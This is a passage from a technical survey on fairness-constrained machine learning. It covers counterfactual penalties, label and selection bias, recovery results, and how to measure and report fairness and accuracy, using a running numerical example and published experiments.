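| 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.0225 |
| ∞ (limit) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

One formula gives the last three columns:

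$$
\text{excess error on fair outcomes}=\operatorname{Var}(A)\,(g-h)^2+b^2
$$

Here g is the gap that remains in the predictions, h is the gap between the groups' fair outcomes at the same U, and b is the difference between the average observed outcome and the average fair outcome.

If the fair outcome is U + 0.5, both h and b are zero, so each increase in λ reduces the error. If it is U + 1, discrimination has held group 0 back without helping group 1, and a fair world would raise group 0 to group 1's level. The penalty still closes the gap, but it keeps the average prediction equal to the average observed outcome, which is half a point too low. This adds 0.25 to the error at every λ. Perfect fairness halves the total error, but group 1's error rises from 0 to 0.25 because the penalty lowers predictions that were right. The wrong level matters to a law school that admits everyone above a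 fixed mark, but not to one that admits the 100 applicants with the highest predictions.

In the last column, the fair outcome is U + 0.25 in group 0 and U + 0.75 in group 1, so half of the observed gap would exist without any unfairness. The best λ is then 0.25, which leaves that half in place. A perfectly fair predictor, which removes the whole gap, has the same error as one trained without the penalty.

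### Label bias and selection bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers often blame biased data for unfair models and then test their fairer models on the same biased data. They consider label bias, where the protected attribute has influenced the recorded outcomes, and selection bias, where the way people were selected for the data has created a link between group and outcome.

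Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give real examples of label bias and selection bias. In the example of label bias, a US health care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so the recorded costs understated how ill Black patients were. In the example of selection bias, the Dutch tax administration used a model to select recipients of childcare benefits for audits, and thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. The model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were more likely to report foreigners than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, fraudulent foreigners were overrepresented in the data.

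Most research on biased data uses yes-or-no outcomes, so this second small example does too. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In each group, 50 applicants have a strong CV, and 40 of them are qualified. The other 50 have a weak CV, and 10 of them are qualified. Managers hire every qualified applicant in group 1, half of the qualified applicants in group 0, and nobody unqualified. A developer then trains a model on the hiring records, using group and CV as inputs.

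In group 0, managers hired only 20 of the 50 people with strong CVs, so the unconstrained model rejects everyone in that group. In group 1, it accepts people with strong CVs and rejects those with weak ones. A fair model applies group 1's rule to both groups.

| Model | Agreement with hiring records | Agreement with actual qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 77.5% | 65% |
| Fair | 72.5% | 80% |

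A counterfactual penalty leads to the fair model here. Group membership doesn't influence anyone's CV, so each person's counterpart has the same CV but belongs to the other group. With squared error, the predicted chance for a strong CV in group 0 starts at 0.4, reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.25 and approaches 0.6 as λ grows. In group 1, it falls from 0.8 towards 0.6. The true chance of being qualified is 0.8 in both groups, so the fair predictions are too low for everyone. The decisions are still the best possible, because they depend only on whether the prediction is above 0.5.

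### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when training on biased data with a fairness constraint produces the classifier that is best on unbiased data. Its main constraint is equal opportunity, a group criterion that requires a classifier to accept the same share of positive cases in each group.

In the hiring example, the rule of accepting strong CVs meets this requirement even on the biased records. It accepts 40 of the 50 people recorded as hired in group 1 and 20 of the 25 in group 0, which is 80% of each. The managers' bias removed positive labels equally often from strong and weak CVs, so it did not change this share. Rejecting everyone in group 0 would fit the records better, but it would reduce that group's share to zero. To meet the requirement, the model would then have to reject everyone in group 1 as well,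 which would lose more accuracy than it gained in group 0.

The general result assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of people in both groups and makes random errors at the same rate, η, in both. Group 0 makes up a share r of the population. Its positive and negative cases stay in the data with probabilities β₊ and β₋, and a positive case that stays then has its label changed to negative with probability ν. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

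$$
(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)\beta_{+}-\eta\beta_{-}\big]>0
$$

$$
(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{-}-\eta(1-2\nu)\beta_{+}\big]>0
$$

The constrained model rejects everyone if the top condition fails and accepts everyone if the bottom one fails. In the hiring example, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and nobody is missing, so both conditions hold as long as group 0 makes up less than 75% of the applicants. More generally, if group 0 is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the constraint works for any amount of these two biases, short of removing or relabelling every positive case. The large, correctly recorded group keeps the model from following the errors in the other group's records.

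Equalised odds, a similar-looking constraint, rules out the best classifier on the biased hiring records because it also requires equal acceptance rates among the negative cases. The best classifier accepts 10 of 50 recorded negatives in group 1 but 30 of 75 in group 0, because 20 qualified people in group 0 with strong CVs are recorded as negatives.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It extends the result to data in which the error rate varies between people, up to a limit. It also shows that when bias acts on the same data repeatedly, the constraint eventually stops recovering the best classifier if each round removes some of group 0's negative cases as well as relabelling positive ones.

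These theorems concern a group constraint and assume that the two groups have equal rates of positive outcomes in the unbiased population. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere, but point to offences that groups commit about equally often despite very different arrest rates. The theorems also assume that the bias affects all positive cases in a group alike. If managers had been most suspicious of strong CVs from group 0, the best rule would no longer satisfy equal opportunity on the records.

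### Selection bias can distort the fairness score

Favier and colleagues assume a fair world that nobody observes directly, and ask what label bias and selection bias do to data from it. In both cases, they assume that the strength of the bias depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Let q be the chance of a positive outcome in the fair world for a person with given features, and q′ the chance in the data. Then

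$$
q'=(1-\nu_{+})\,q+\nu_{-}(1-q)\quad\text{(label bias)},\qquad
\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\delta\,\frac{q}{1-q}\quad\text{(selection bias)}
$$

where ν₊ and ν₋ are the shares of positive and negative labels that the bias reverses in that person's group. The factor δ is the chance that a positive case enters the data divided by the chance that a negative case does.

Unlike label bias, selection bias changes the mix of people in the data, and this can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose the managers judged everyone correctly, but half of the qualified applicants in group 0 are missing from the records. Group 0 then has 30 people with strong CVs and 45 with weak ones. A model that gives everyone the true chances, 0.8 for a strong CV and 0.2 for a weak one, has an average prediction of 0.5 in group 1 but 0.44 in group 0. By the standard of demographic parity, the correct model is unfair by 6 percentage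 points.

A penalty on the difference between the groups' averages would push the model away from the right answer. Raising all predictions for group 0 by 0.06 would make the averages match in these records, but the model would then favour group 0 among all applicants. Favier and colleagues prove that this distortion occurs whenever selection works against positive cases in one group but not the other, unless the features carry no information about the outcome.

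A counterfactual penalty avoids the problem if the counterparts are correct, because each person's counterpart then has the same CV and the correct model shows no gap, whoever is missing from the records. But optimal transport would learn the pairing from the biased records, in which 40% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have strong CVs. It would pair a tenth of group 0 with people with better CVs. The correct model would then show an average gap of 0.06, the same false signal as before.

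### Counterfactual fairness in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask when the best counterfactually fair predictor on biased data is also the best of all predictors in an unbiased population. They assume that group and outcome are related only through the bias in the data, and that the features predict the outcome only through a part that the protected attribute does not influence. Under these assumptions, they prove that the two predictors are the same in either of these cases:

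- People entered the data depending on their group and outcome, and the overall share of positive outcomes is the same in the data as in the unbiased population.
- People entered the data depending on their group and features.

The hiring example shows why the overall share of qualified people matters. With half of group 0's qualified applicants missing, a fair model trained on the records predicts 0.75 for a strong CV and 0.16 for a weak one, because the missing people lower the average. If half of group 1's unqualified applicants were missing too, the records would contain as many qualified as unqualified people, as the full population does, and the fair model would predict exactly 0.8 and 0.2.

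The theorem does not cover label bias. Anthis and Veitch explain that this case has no simple conditions, because the result depends on how the true outcomes became the recorded ones. This matches the running example, where the penalty closes the gap but can't set the level.

They also show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity under label bias, to equalised odds under selection by outcome, and to calibration under selection by features. Calibration requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group. The correct model in the hiring example satisfies equalised odds, since its average prediction is 0.68 for qualified people and 0.32 for unqualified people in both groups. It fails demographic parity, so an auditor who applied that criterion would wrongly reject it.

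Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult income data. They randomly assigned half of the people to an invented protected group and changed the recorded race of most people in it, so that the protected attribute affected a feature. They then added one kind of bias at a time. The table compares the unconstrained predictor with a counterfactually fair one.

| Bias added | Accuracy on biased data | Accuracy on unbiased data | Trained on unbiased data |
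|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 82.8% to 77.0% | 80.3% to 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection by outcome | 87.7% to 86.1% | 85.7% to 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection by features | 86.6% to 86.6% | 87.0% to 87.0% | 86.8% |

When the training data are selected by outcome, the fair predictor does as well as one trained on unbiased data. When the labels are biased, fairness improves accuracy on the true outcomes but recovers only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the bias.

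The fair predictor in this experiment keeps the person's actual features, sets the protected attribute to each group in turn, and averages the unconstrained model's predictions. It uses no penalty and, unlike the averaging method of Zhou and colleagues, does not change the features. Like Dong and Quan's penalty, this predictor would leave the gap of 1 in the running example. It works when the part of the features that the protected attribute does not influence can be identified without knowing the person's group, as the experiment's design ensures.

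### Experiments with added bias

Wick and colleagues needed outcomes that were fair by construction, so they simulated them. They generated some datasets entirely from a probabilistic model in which the true label does not depend on group. For others, they took the COMPAS records, treated the reoffending labels as unbiased, and added label bias themselves. In the main COMPAS test, they also removed some test records so that both groups had the same rate of reoffending.

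Their penalty is a group penalty that does not involve counterparts: the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. They compared six classifiers over ten random datasets or splits, including an ordinary classifier, one with the penalty on its training data and one with the penalty on separate unlabelled data. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

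The fairer classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary classifier on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the unbiased labels. Their advantage on the unbiased labels grew with the amount of label bias.

The result changed when they kept the real difference in reoffending rates between the groups. With little label bias, the fairness methods reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels, because they removed a difference that was part of the assumed truth. The methods improved accuracy on those labels when there was more label bias. The formula for the running example predicts this pattern, since full fairness reduces the error only if more than half of the observed gap is unfair.

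In another experiment, Wick and colleagues fixed label bias at 20% and added selection bias to the training data by making positive cases rarer in the protected group. The ordinary classifier became increasingly unfair to this group. The classifier with the penalty on its training data and one trained on reweighted data both overcorrected, becoming unfair to the other group, and lost accuracy even on the biased labels. Only the classifier with the penalty on unlabelled data stayed close to parity, and it was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on both sets of labels.

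Favier and colleagues explain these results with their theory. Under label bias, a model's parity score is the same on biased and unbiased data, so reducing that score moves the model towards the fair one. Under selection bias, the fair model's parity score on the training data is not zero, so a method that forces the score to zero overshoots. The unlabelled data in the experiment had no selection bias, so it gave the right target.

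They also explain why the ordinary classifier's score on the biased labels first fell and then rose as label bias increased. At first, the bias adds uncertainty to the labels. When the bias is very strong, a person's group largely determines the label, so a model can do well by predicting from group alone. High accuracy on recorded outcomes can therefore be a sign of severe discrimination.

Favier and colleagues' own simulations gave partly similar results. Under label bias, adversarial debiasing did best of the methods they tested, but it did poorly under selection bias. Reweighting, which should in theory correct selection bias, did worse than expected. They suspect the cause was the random-forest classifier they combined it with.

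In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), an anonymous referee called the method's assumption of fair unlabelled data a critical limitation and said it was not obvious how to collect such data. For hiring, a developer would need CVs from a representative sample of potential applicants, including those who never applied. The same referee objected that all the experiments were synthetic. The COMPAS records are real, but their labels are not an unbiased record of who reoffended. As Wick and colleagues acknowledge, the labels cover only two years and count everyone the police did not catch as not having reoffended.

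### Human guesses and actual school results

A stronger test uses outcomes that don't depend on the researchers' assumptions. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset on the school performance of 856 pupils that labels each pupil with both a person's guess at the pupil's result and the actual result. The sensitive attributes are the pupil's sex and the parents' education. They trained models on the guesses, applied ten fairness methods at various strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits.

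As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell on further guesses but rose on actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results. A developer who chose the method that lost the least accuracy on the biased guesses could therefore choose one of the worst at predicting actual results.

Nobody adjusted the actual results to make the groups equal, so the design of the test did not guarantee this gain. The actual results are less biased than the guesses, but they can still reflect unequal treatment at school, and Defrance and colleagues say that some bias probably remains. The experiment shows that fairness methods can remove bias that human judges add to a record, at least in one small dataset. It is weaker evidence about data like the law school records, in which the grades themselves may be unfair and no better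 measure exists.

All ten methods aim at group fairness. Several add a penalty to the loss, but none penalises counterfactual gaps. Defrance and colleagues leave causal definitions of fairness to future work.

### A fictitious fair world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define the fair outcome causally, as the one in a "fictitious and normatively desired" (FiND) world where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Bothmann and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the FiND world, start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally, and argue that society has to decide who counts as equal for a given task. If society decides that people who differ only because of race are equals, a fair decision has to rely on what their records would have been without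 the effects of race. A variant of the definition keeps the effects that society considers acceptable.

Leininger and colleagues first simulated loan applications, with the credit amount, debt and age as features. In 25 runs, they generated a real world, in which the protected attribute affected the amount, the debt and the risk of default, and a FiND world, in which it affected nothing. They trained boosted trees on the real-world data with another group penalty, this one on the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions. They increased its weight in equal steps until the difference was below one percentage point.

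As the penalty weight rose, the same models' AUROC fell on real-world test data but rose on FiND-world test data. The simulation confirms the reasoning behind the running example for a flexible model and several features, but the researchers specified the fair world themselves.

They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants, who made up 5.2% of the total. Nobody can observe the FiND world for these people, so Leininger and colleagues estimated it with fairadapt, the method described earlier, and separately with warping, which replaces each Black applicant's value on each variable with the value at the same rank among white applicants.

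Again, a stronger penalty lowered the AUROC on the recorded decisions and raised it on both adjusted versions of the test data. The changes were small, partly because so few applicants were Black.

The rise does not justify Leininger and colleagues' conclusion that the adjusted data are a good approximation of the FiND world. Both methods make the two groups' approval rates nearly equal, so a model with equal average predictions should fit the adjusted data better, whether or not the adjustment changed the right people's outcomes. Approving randomly chosen Black applicants until the rates matched could produce a similar rise. The outcome is also the lender's decision, not repayment, so the test can't show whether the additional approvals would have been sound.

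The AUROC also does not reflect errors in the level of the predictions, because it depends only on their order. Warping raises group 0 to the level of group 1, which corresponds to a fair outcome of U + 1 in the running example. Warping in the other direction, which Leininger and colleagues note is equally feasible, corresponds to a fair outcome of U. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, but a lender that set interest rates from the predictions would charge each borrower a different rate in one case than in the other.

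### Is the gain circular?

In most of these experiments, researchers assumed that the fair outcomes satisfy a fairness criterion and then found that models closer to the criterion predict those outcomes better. Dutta, Wei and colleagues make this worry about circularity more precise in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019). They prove that for any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy on biased data, there are "ideal" distributions on which fairness and accuracy agree. The existence of some fair world in which a model does well is therefore not evidence for that model. In the running example, one could even define the fair outcome as the output of any chosen predictor plus noise, and that predictor would then have the lowest possible error.

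Wick and colleagues respond to the objection that their argument assumes its conclusion. They point out that a random classifier also satisfies demographic parity, so a fairer model does not have to be more accurate, even if the true labels are fair. They are right, so their experiments could have failed. But the reply supports only the step from fair outcomes to more accurate models. The assumption that the true outcomes are fair still needs separate support.

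In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), Cooper, Abrams and Na argue that if the labels are wrong for the people a fairness method is meant to help, it is sometimes correct to classify those people differently from their labels. They consider a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on such labels a tautology, because it is a trade-off between fairness and past unfairness. Using recorded outcomes therefore also assumes that they contain no bias, and much of the research leaves this assumption unstated. Both kinds of test thus depend on assumptions, but the argument doesn't show which assumption is right for a given dataset.

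Data can sometimes rule out a proposed fair world. Favier and colleagues give an invented example with these records:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

Label bias alone can't explain these records if men and women have the same rate of positive outcomes in the fair world. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Since the bias is supposed to affect all men with the same true outcome alike, it can't have changed any man's label, so the fair rate for men must be the recorded 45 of 63, or 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at least two thirds of women's true positives kept their labels. The recorded rate for women is 10 of 37, so their fair rate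 is at most 15 of 37, or 41%.

Exactly the same data would result from another fair world, where men and women with the same degree have the same chance of a positive outcome, if the bias changed a third of women's positive labels to negative. In that world, the difference in degrees between men and women is acceptable. The test can therefore rule out one account without showing which of the others is correct. It also requires exact knowledge of the probabilities in the data, which Favier and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain in practice.

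A developer may not need to know the fair outcomes exactly. In the running example, any penalty improves on the unconstrained predictor if the fair part of the gap is small enough:

$$
h<\tfrac{1}{2}(d+g)
$$

where d is the original gap, g is the gap that the penalty leaves and h is the gap between fair outcomes. Closing the gap completely reduces the error on fair outcomes only if less than 50% of the original gap is fair. With λ = 1 the limit is 60%, and with λ = 0.25 it is 75%. None of these limits depends on the level of the fair outcomes, because the wrong level adds the same error at every λ.

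The best penalty weight also follows from the fair share of the gap, s = h/d:

$$
\lambda=\operatorname{Var}(A)\,\frac{1-s}{s}
$$

In the running example, the best λ is 1 if a fifth of the gap is fair and about 0.06 if four fifths of it is. Two people who disagree about the fair world can therefore state their disagreement as two values of s. They can't tell which value is right from recorded outcomes alone and need other evidence, such as the pupils' actual results or another less biased measurement.

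## Which measurements suit a fairness-constrained model

The right measurements for a penalised predictor depend on what its predictions are for, and the usual ones can mislead on recorded data. Squared error rises as the penalty closes the gap between groups, even if the predictor ranks the members of each group exactly as before. The rate of changed decisions can be low even when the gaps in the underlying scores are large.

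### Errors and rankings

In the running example, an outcome above 0.5 counts as a success, and the model predicts success when its prediction is above 0.5. The table shows several measures of the same predictor as λ rises. Pooled AUROC compares people regardless of group, while within-group AUROC compares only members of the same group. Kendall's tau here compares the predictions with the numerical outcomes.

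| λ | Squared error | Accuracy | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each group | Tau within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 76.9% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 76.0% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 74.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ∞ (limit) | 1.25 | 73.1% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last two columns stay constant because the penalty shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. Squared error, accuracy and pooled AUROC get worse because the recorded outcomes still contain the one-point difference between the groups. In 54% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC, the two people come from different groups, and the unconstrained predictor gets many of these right by placing group 1 higher. A predictor that used only group membership would have a pooled AUROC of 0.64 but an AUROC of 0.5 within each group.

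For numerical outcomes, a developer can separate the shift from the rest of the error by subtracting each group's average error before squaring. In the running example, the remaining error is 1 at every λ. At perfect fairness, predictions are on average half a point too high for group 0 and half a point too low for group 1. These average errors belong in the results too, because the shift is a mistake if the difference between the groups was fair.

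Within-group measures ignore such shifts, but any bias in the order of the recorded outcomes still affects them. In the earlier example with two traits, every swap within group 1 counts as an error against the expected grades. If teachers overrate confidence in that group, these swaps would improve the ranking but lower the AUROC on recorded grades.

### Gaps and switched decisions

The average counterfactual gap is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the prediction, but it does not show how the gaps vary across people. The share of people whose gap is within a tolerance shows some of this variation, but not how far the other gaps exceed the tolerance. It can also jump from zero to 100% after a tiny change in λ. Adding a high percentile, such as the gap that 95% of people do not exceed, addresses both weaknesses.

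Reporting the average gap for each group gives limited information when there are only two groups. If the counterparts are correct and the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, the two averages are equal, because the gap between a person and their counterpart is the same whichever of the two it is measured from. Unequal averages suggest that one of these assumptions fails. The sign of the gap is needed to show which group gains.

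For yes-or-no decisions, the switch rate is the share of people whose counterpart receives a different decision. *The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) splits this rate by direction. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people whose counterparts the model accepts, and the negative switch rate is the share of accepted people whose counterparts it rejects. The paper recommends computing both for each group, since a high overall rate does not show whom the model favours.

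The next table applies this to the unconstrained predictor in the running example, which has a gap of 1 for everyone.

| Cut-off | Share of group 1 accepted | Overall switch rate | Negative switch rate in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 55% |
| 2 | 16% | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 94% |

As the cut-off rises, the overall switch rate falls to almost zero because the model rejects most people whatever their group. Yet it would reject nearly everyone it accepts from group 1 if they were in group 0.

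### What a threshold hides or exaggerates

A cut-off turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, which can hide gaps between the scores. Pinto and colleagues give the example of people whose scores fall from 90% to 55% in the counterfactual. With a cut-off of 50%, no decision changes, so the switch rate is zero. Dong and Quan's synthetic test had such a hidden gap. Before they added their penalty, the difference in F1 score was 0.0000, although the predicted scores differed slightly.

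The opposite happens when many scores lie close to the cut-off. A model that gives everyone in one group 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49 has a switch rate of 100% and a gap of 0.02. Pinto and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. When they changed patients from smokers to non-smokers, the root mean squared change in the smokers' scores was only 0.09, but 29% of their predictions switched. Among smokers for whom the model had predicted no complications, 55% switched.

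Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, avoid cut-offs because companies that use a general-purpose classifier often set their own. A model that is fair at one cut-off may be unfair at the next customer's. They use two measures:

- Average Counterfactual Variance takes sets of texts that differ only in an identity term, computes the variance of the scores in each set, and averages over the sets. With two texts in a set, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap.
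- Sliced Averages are the average scores of safe texts, and separately of unsafe texts, that mention each subgroup.

The variance shows which category, such as religion, has a problem, and the averages show which subgroup the model treats worst. Sturman and colleagues combined three existing classifiers in a small model and retrained it with extra weight on the worst-treated subgroups. The variance fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. On the original test set, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model finds harmful texts across all cut-offs, fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence.

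They note that the measures are better for comparing models than for judging one alone. Even comparisons require scores on the same scale, because dividing every score by ten reduces the variance a hundredfold but leaves the model's decisions unchanged if the cut-off is also divided by ten.

### Group measures and the image classifiers

A predictor can have almost no counterfactual gap and still treat groups very differently. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on two collections of face photographs. The classifiers recognised blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW, with sex as the protected attribute.

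Jung and colleagues made the counterparts with an image-editing model that changed features such as facial hair and jawline. After five people checked the results, 230 CelebA images and 144 LFW images remained. They then trained networks in three ways: normally, with a penalty on the squared distance between the logits for the original and edited photographs, and with that penalty plus distillation. Distillation trains the network to match the average of a normally trained network's outputs for the two photographs.

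The last column of the table gives the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label receive a given prediction. It is zero if the classifier satisfies equalised odds.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Switch rate | Difference between sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, normal | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
| CelebA, penalty | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| CelebA, penalty and distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |
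| LFW, normal | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| LFW, penalty | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| LFW, penalty and distillation | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 |

The penalty cut the switch rate by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the difference between the sexes rose slightly on both datasets. These increases could be chance. Over four random seeds, the difference on CelebA had a standard deviation of 5.6 points with normal training and 1.7 with the penalty.

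Jung and colleagues attribute the result to features that correlate with sex but are not caused by it, such as hair length. When a photograph of a long-haired woman is edited to show a man, the hair stays long, so a classifier can rely on hair length and still make the same prediction for both photographs. If 80% of women and 20% of men had long hair, a classifier that used only hair length would have a switch rate of zero but a 60-point difference between the sexes in its predictions.

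In a test of this explanation, editing the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs changed 15% of the predictions after normal training, 20% with the penalty and 11% with distillation. The penalty seems to have made the network replace one shortcut with another.

Rosenblatt and Witter's argument that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity does not cover such cases, because it requires background factors to be independent of the protected attribute. Tabular data can violate this condition too, for example when hidden common causes link race to neighbourhood. A developer who reports only the counterfactual gap would miss the resulting difference between groups.

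But a predictor can't be expected to pass every group test. For the counterfactually fair predictor in Anthis and Veitch's experiment with the Adult data, the differences between groups were:

| Bias in the records | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

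In each row, the predictor passes the test that, under the theory, suits that row's kind of bias, and fails the other two. The developer should therefore state which bias seems likely before choosing the main group measure, and report the other measures for information.

### Calibration

Calibration shows the largest failure in that table. Among people in the running example with a prediction of 1, the average outcome without a penalty is 1 in both groups. At perfect fairness, it is 0.5 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1, because the predictor no longer reflects the difference in outcomes between the groups.

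At a finite λ, calibration worsens by as much as fairness improves, because the counterfactual gap and the difference in average outcomes always add up to 1, the original gap. With λ = 0.25, the average outcomes are 0.75 and 1.25, and with λ = 1 they are 0.6 and 1.4.

A calibration check on the whole population can miss errors that cancel between the two groups. At perfect fairness, the average outcome of everyone with a prediction of 1 is exactly 1, even though the predictions are miscalibrated within each group. The check therefore has to be separate for each group. However, correcting the predictions separately for each group would undo the penalty's effect. Each prediction would be replaced with the average outcome of the group members who received it. The corrected predictions would be U in group 0 and U + 1 in group 1, which restores the gap of 1.

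Whether the calibration failure matters depends on whether the recorded difference between the groups is real. If the fair outcome is U + 0.5 for everyone, the perfectly fair predictor is calibrated to it in both groups and the unconstrained predictor is not. If the difference is real, as it might be for the cost of insurance claims, an insurer that set premiums equal to the fair predictions would charge each member of group 0 half a point too much and each member of group 1 half a point too little.

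### Three uses

| Use | Quality of prediction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for fixed places | AUROC or rank correlation within groups, average outcome of those selected | Places per group, share of selected people whose counterparts would miss out |
| Predicting an amount | Squared error and average error in each group | Average gap and 95th percentile, calibration in each group |
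| Yes-or-no decision | Error rates in each group at the actual cut-off | Switch rates by direction and group, average gap in the scores |

Accuracy at a fixed cut-off is of little use when the number of places is fixed, because the cut-off moves as λ changes. Suppose a school in the running example admits the top 10% of applicants. Group 0 receives 13% of the places without a penalty and half of them at perfect fairness, although nobody's rank within their group changes. The average recorded outcome of the admitted students falls from 2.46 to 2.25. If the fair outcome is U + 0.5, their average fair outcome rises from 2.09 to 2.25.

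When a model's output is an amount, such as a price or a salary, its exact value affects people, so the full size of any error matters even if the model ranks people well within each group.

Decisions should be judged by their error rates at the cut-off in use. The scores also matter if the cut-off may change or if a person sees them before making the final decision. Defrance and colleagues therefore test fairness on both scores and decisions. They also divide each group's rate by the overall rate, which is useful when positive decisions are rare. Acceptance rates of 2% and 4% differ by two percentage points, as do rates of 50% and 52%, but in the first case one group is twice as likely to be accepted as the other.

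### A reporting procedure

The developer should first train the model at many values of λ and plot each error measure against the average gap. If each method is compared at only one point, one can look more accurate just because its gap is larger. The gap is a better horizontal axis than λ because the meaning of λ changes with the units and the type of penalty. If the developer selects one λ for use, they should choose it using validation data and report results on separate test data.

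Each point needs an estimate of its uncertainty, from repeated splits of the data and repeated training runs. Switch rates can be especially uncertain because high-quality counterparts are scarce. On 230 images, a switch rate of 2.5% is about six photographs. Results for each group, and for combinations such as sex and race, need their own intervals because estimates tend to be least certain for the smallest groups.

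Random splits do not show what happens if the counterparts are wrong. Pinto and colleagues tested one heart disease model with two sets of counterparts that changed the patients' sex. The switch rate was 35.6% when they matched percentiles for each feature and 21.3% when they used GANs. The choice of features to change also affected the rate. In the surgery data, the smokers' switch rate rose from 15% to 29% when the researchers removed the association between smoking and sex before generating counterparts.

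Their percentile method also matches each person to a counterpart with the same recorded outcome, which can hide part of the attribute's effect. In the running example, a person in group 0 would have a counterpart in group 1 who scores only half a point higher, so the unconstrained gap would appear to be 0.5 instead of 1.

It therefore makes sense to test with a causal model that played no part in training. If the training counterparts came from fitted equations, De Lara and colleagues' optimal transport method could supply the test pairs. The two methods agree under some assumptions, so agreement doesn't prove that either is right, but a large disagreement suggests that at least one is wrong.

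Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, go further and test under many causal graphs. They run a causal discovery algorithm on resampled data, subject to constraints from the user, and compute the switch rates under every graph it finds. In a synthetic test with two features, these were the positive switch rates for boosted trees when the attribute changed from 0 to 1:

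| Assumption | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| Neither feature causes the attribute | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| The attribute does not directly cause the first feature | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

The last two intervals do not overlap, so a narrow interval can reflect a strong assumption rather than good evidence. On COMPAS, Valério and colleagues assumed that no other feature causes race and that there are no hidden common causes. Their three classifiers had positive switch rates of 27% to 42% for white defendants whose race was counterfactually changed to African American. Rho and colleagues, who allowed hidden common causes, had inferred a graph in which race has no effect on the official score. The two studies differ in their classifiers as well as their assumptions, but a report that used only one of the graphs would not show the disagreement.

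The developer can report the largest average squared gap that hidden common causes could produce within a given limit on their strength. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) warns that setting every correlation to the limit may not produce the largest gap, and may not even be possible. If one hidden factor has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated.

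The final step is to recompute the errors under several assumptions about label bias. Suppose people agree that between none and half of the gap in the running example is fair, and that the average level of the outcomes is right. A λ of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the gap, then has the smallest worst-case excess error on fair outcomes. That error is at most 0.016, while the excess error under perfect fairness could be as high as 0.0625.

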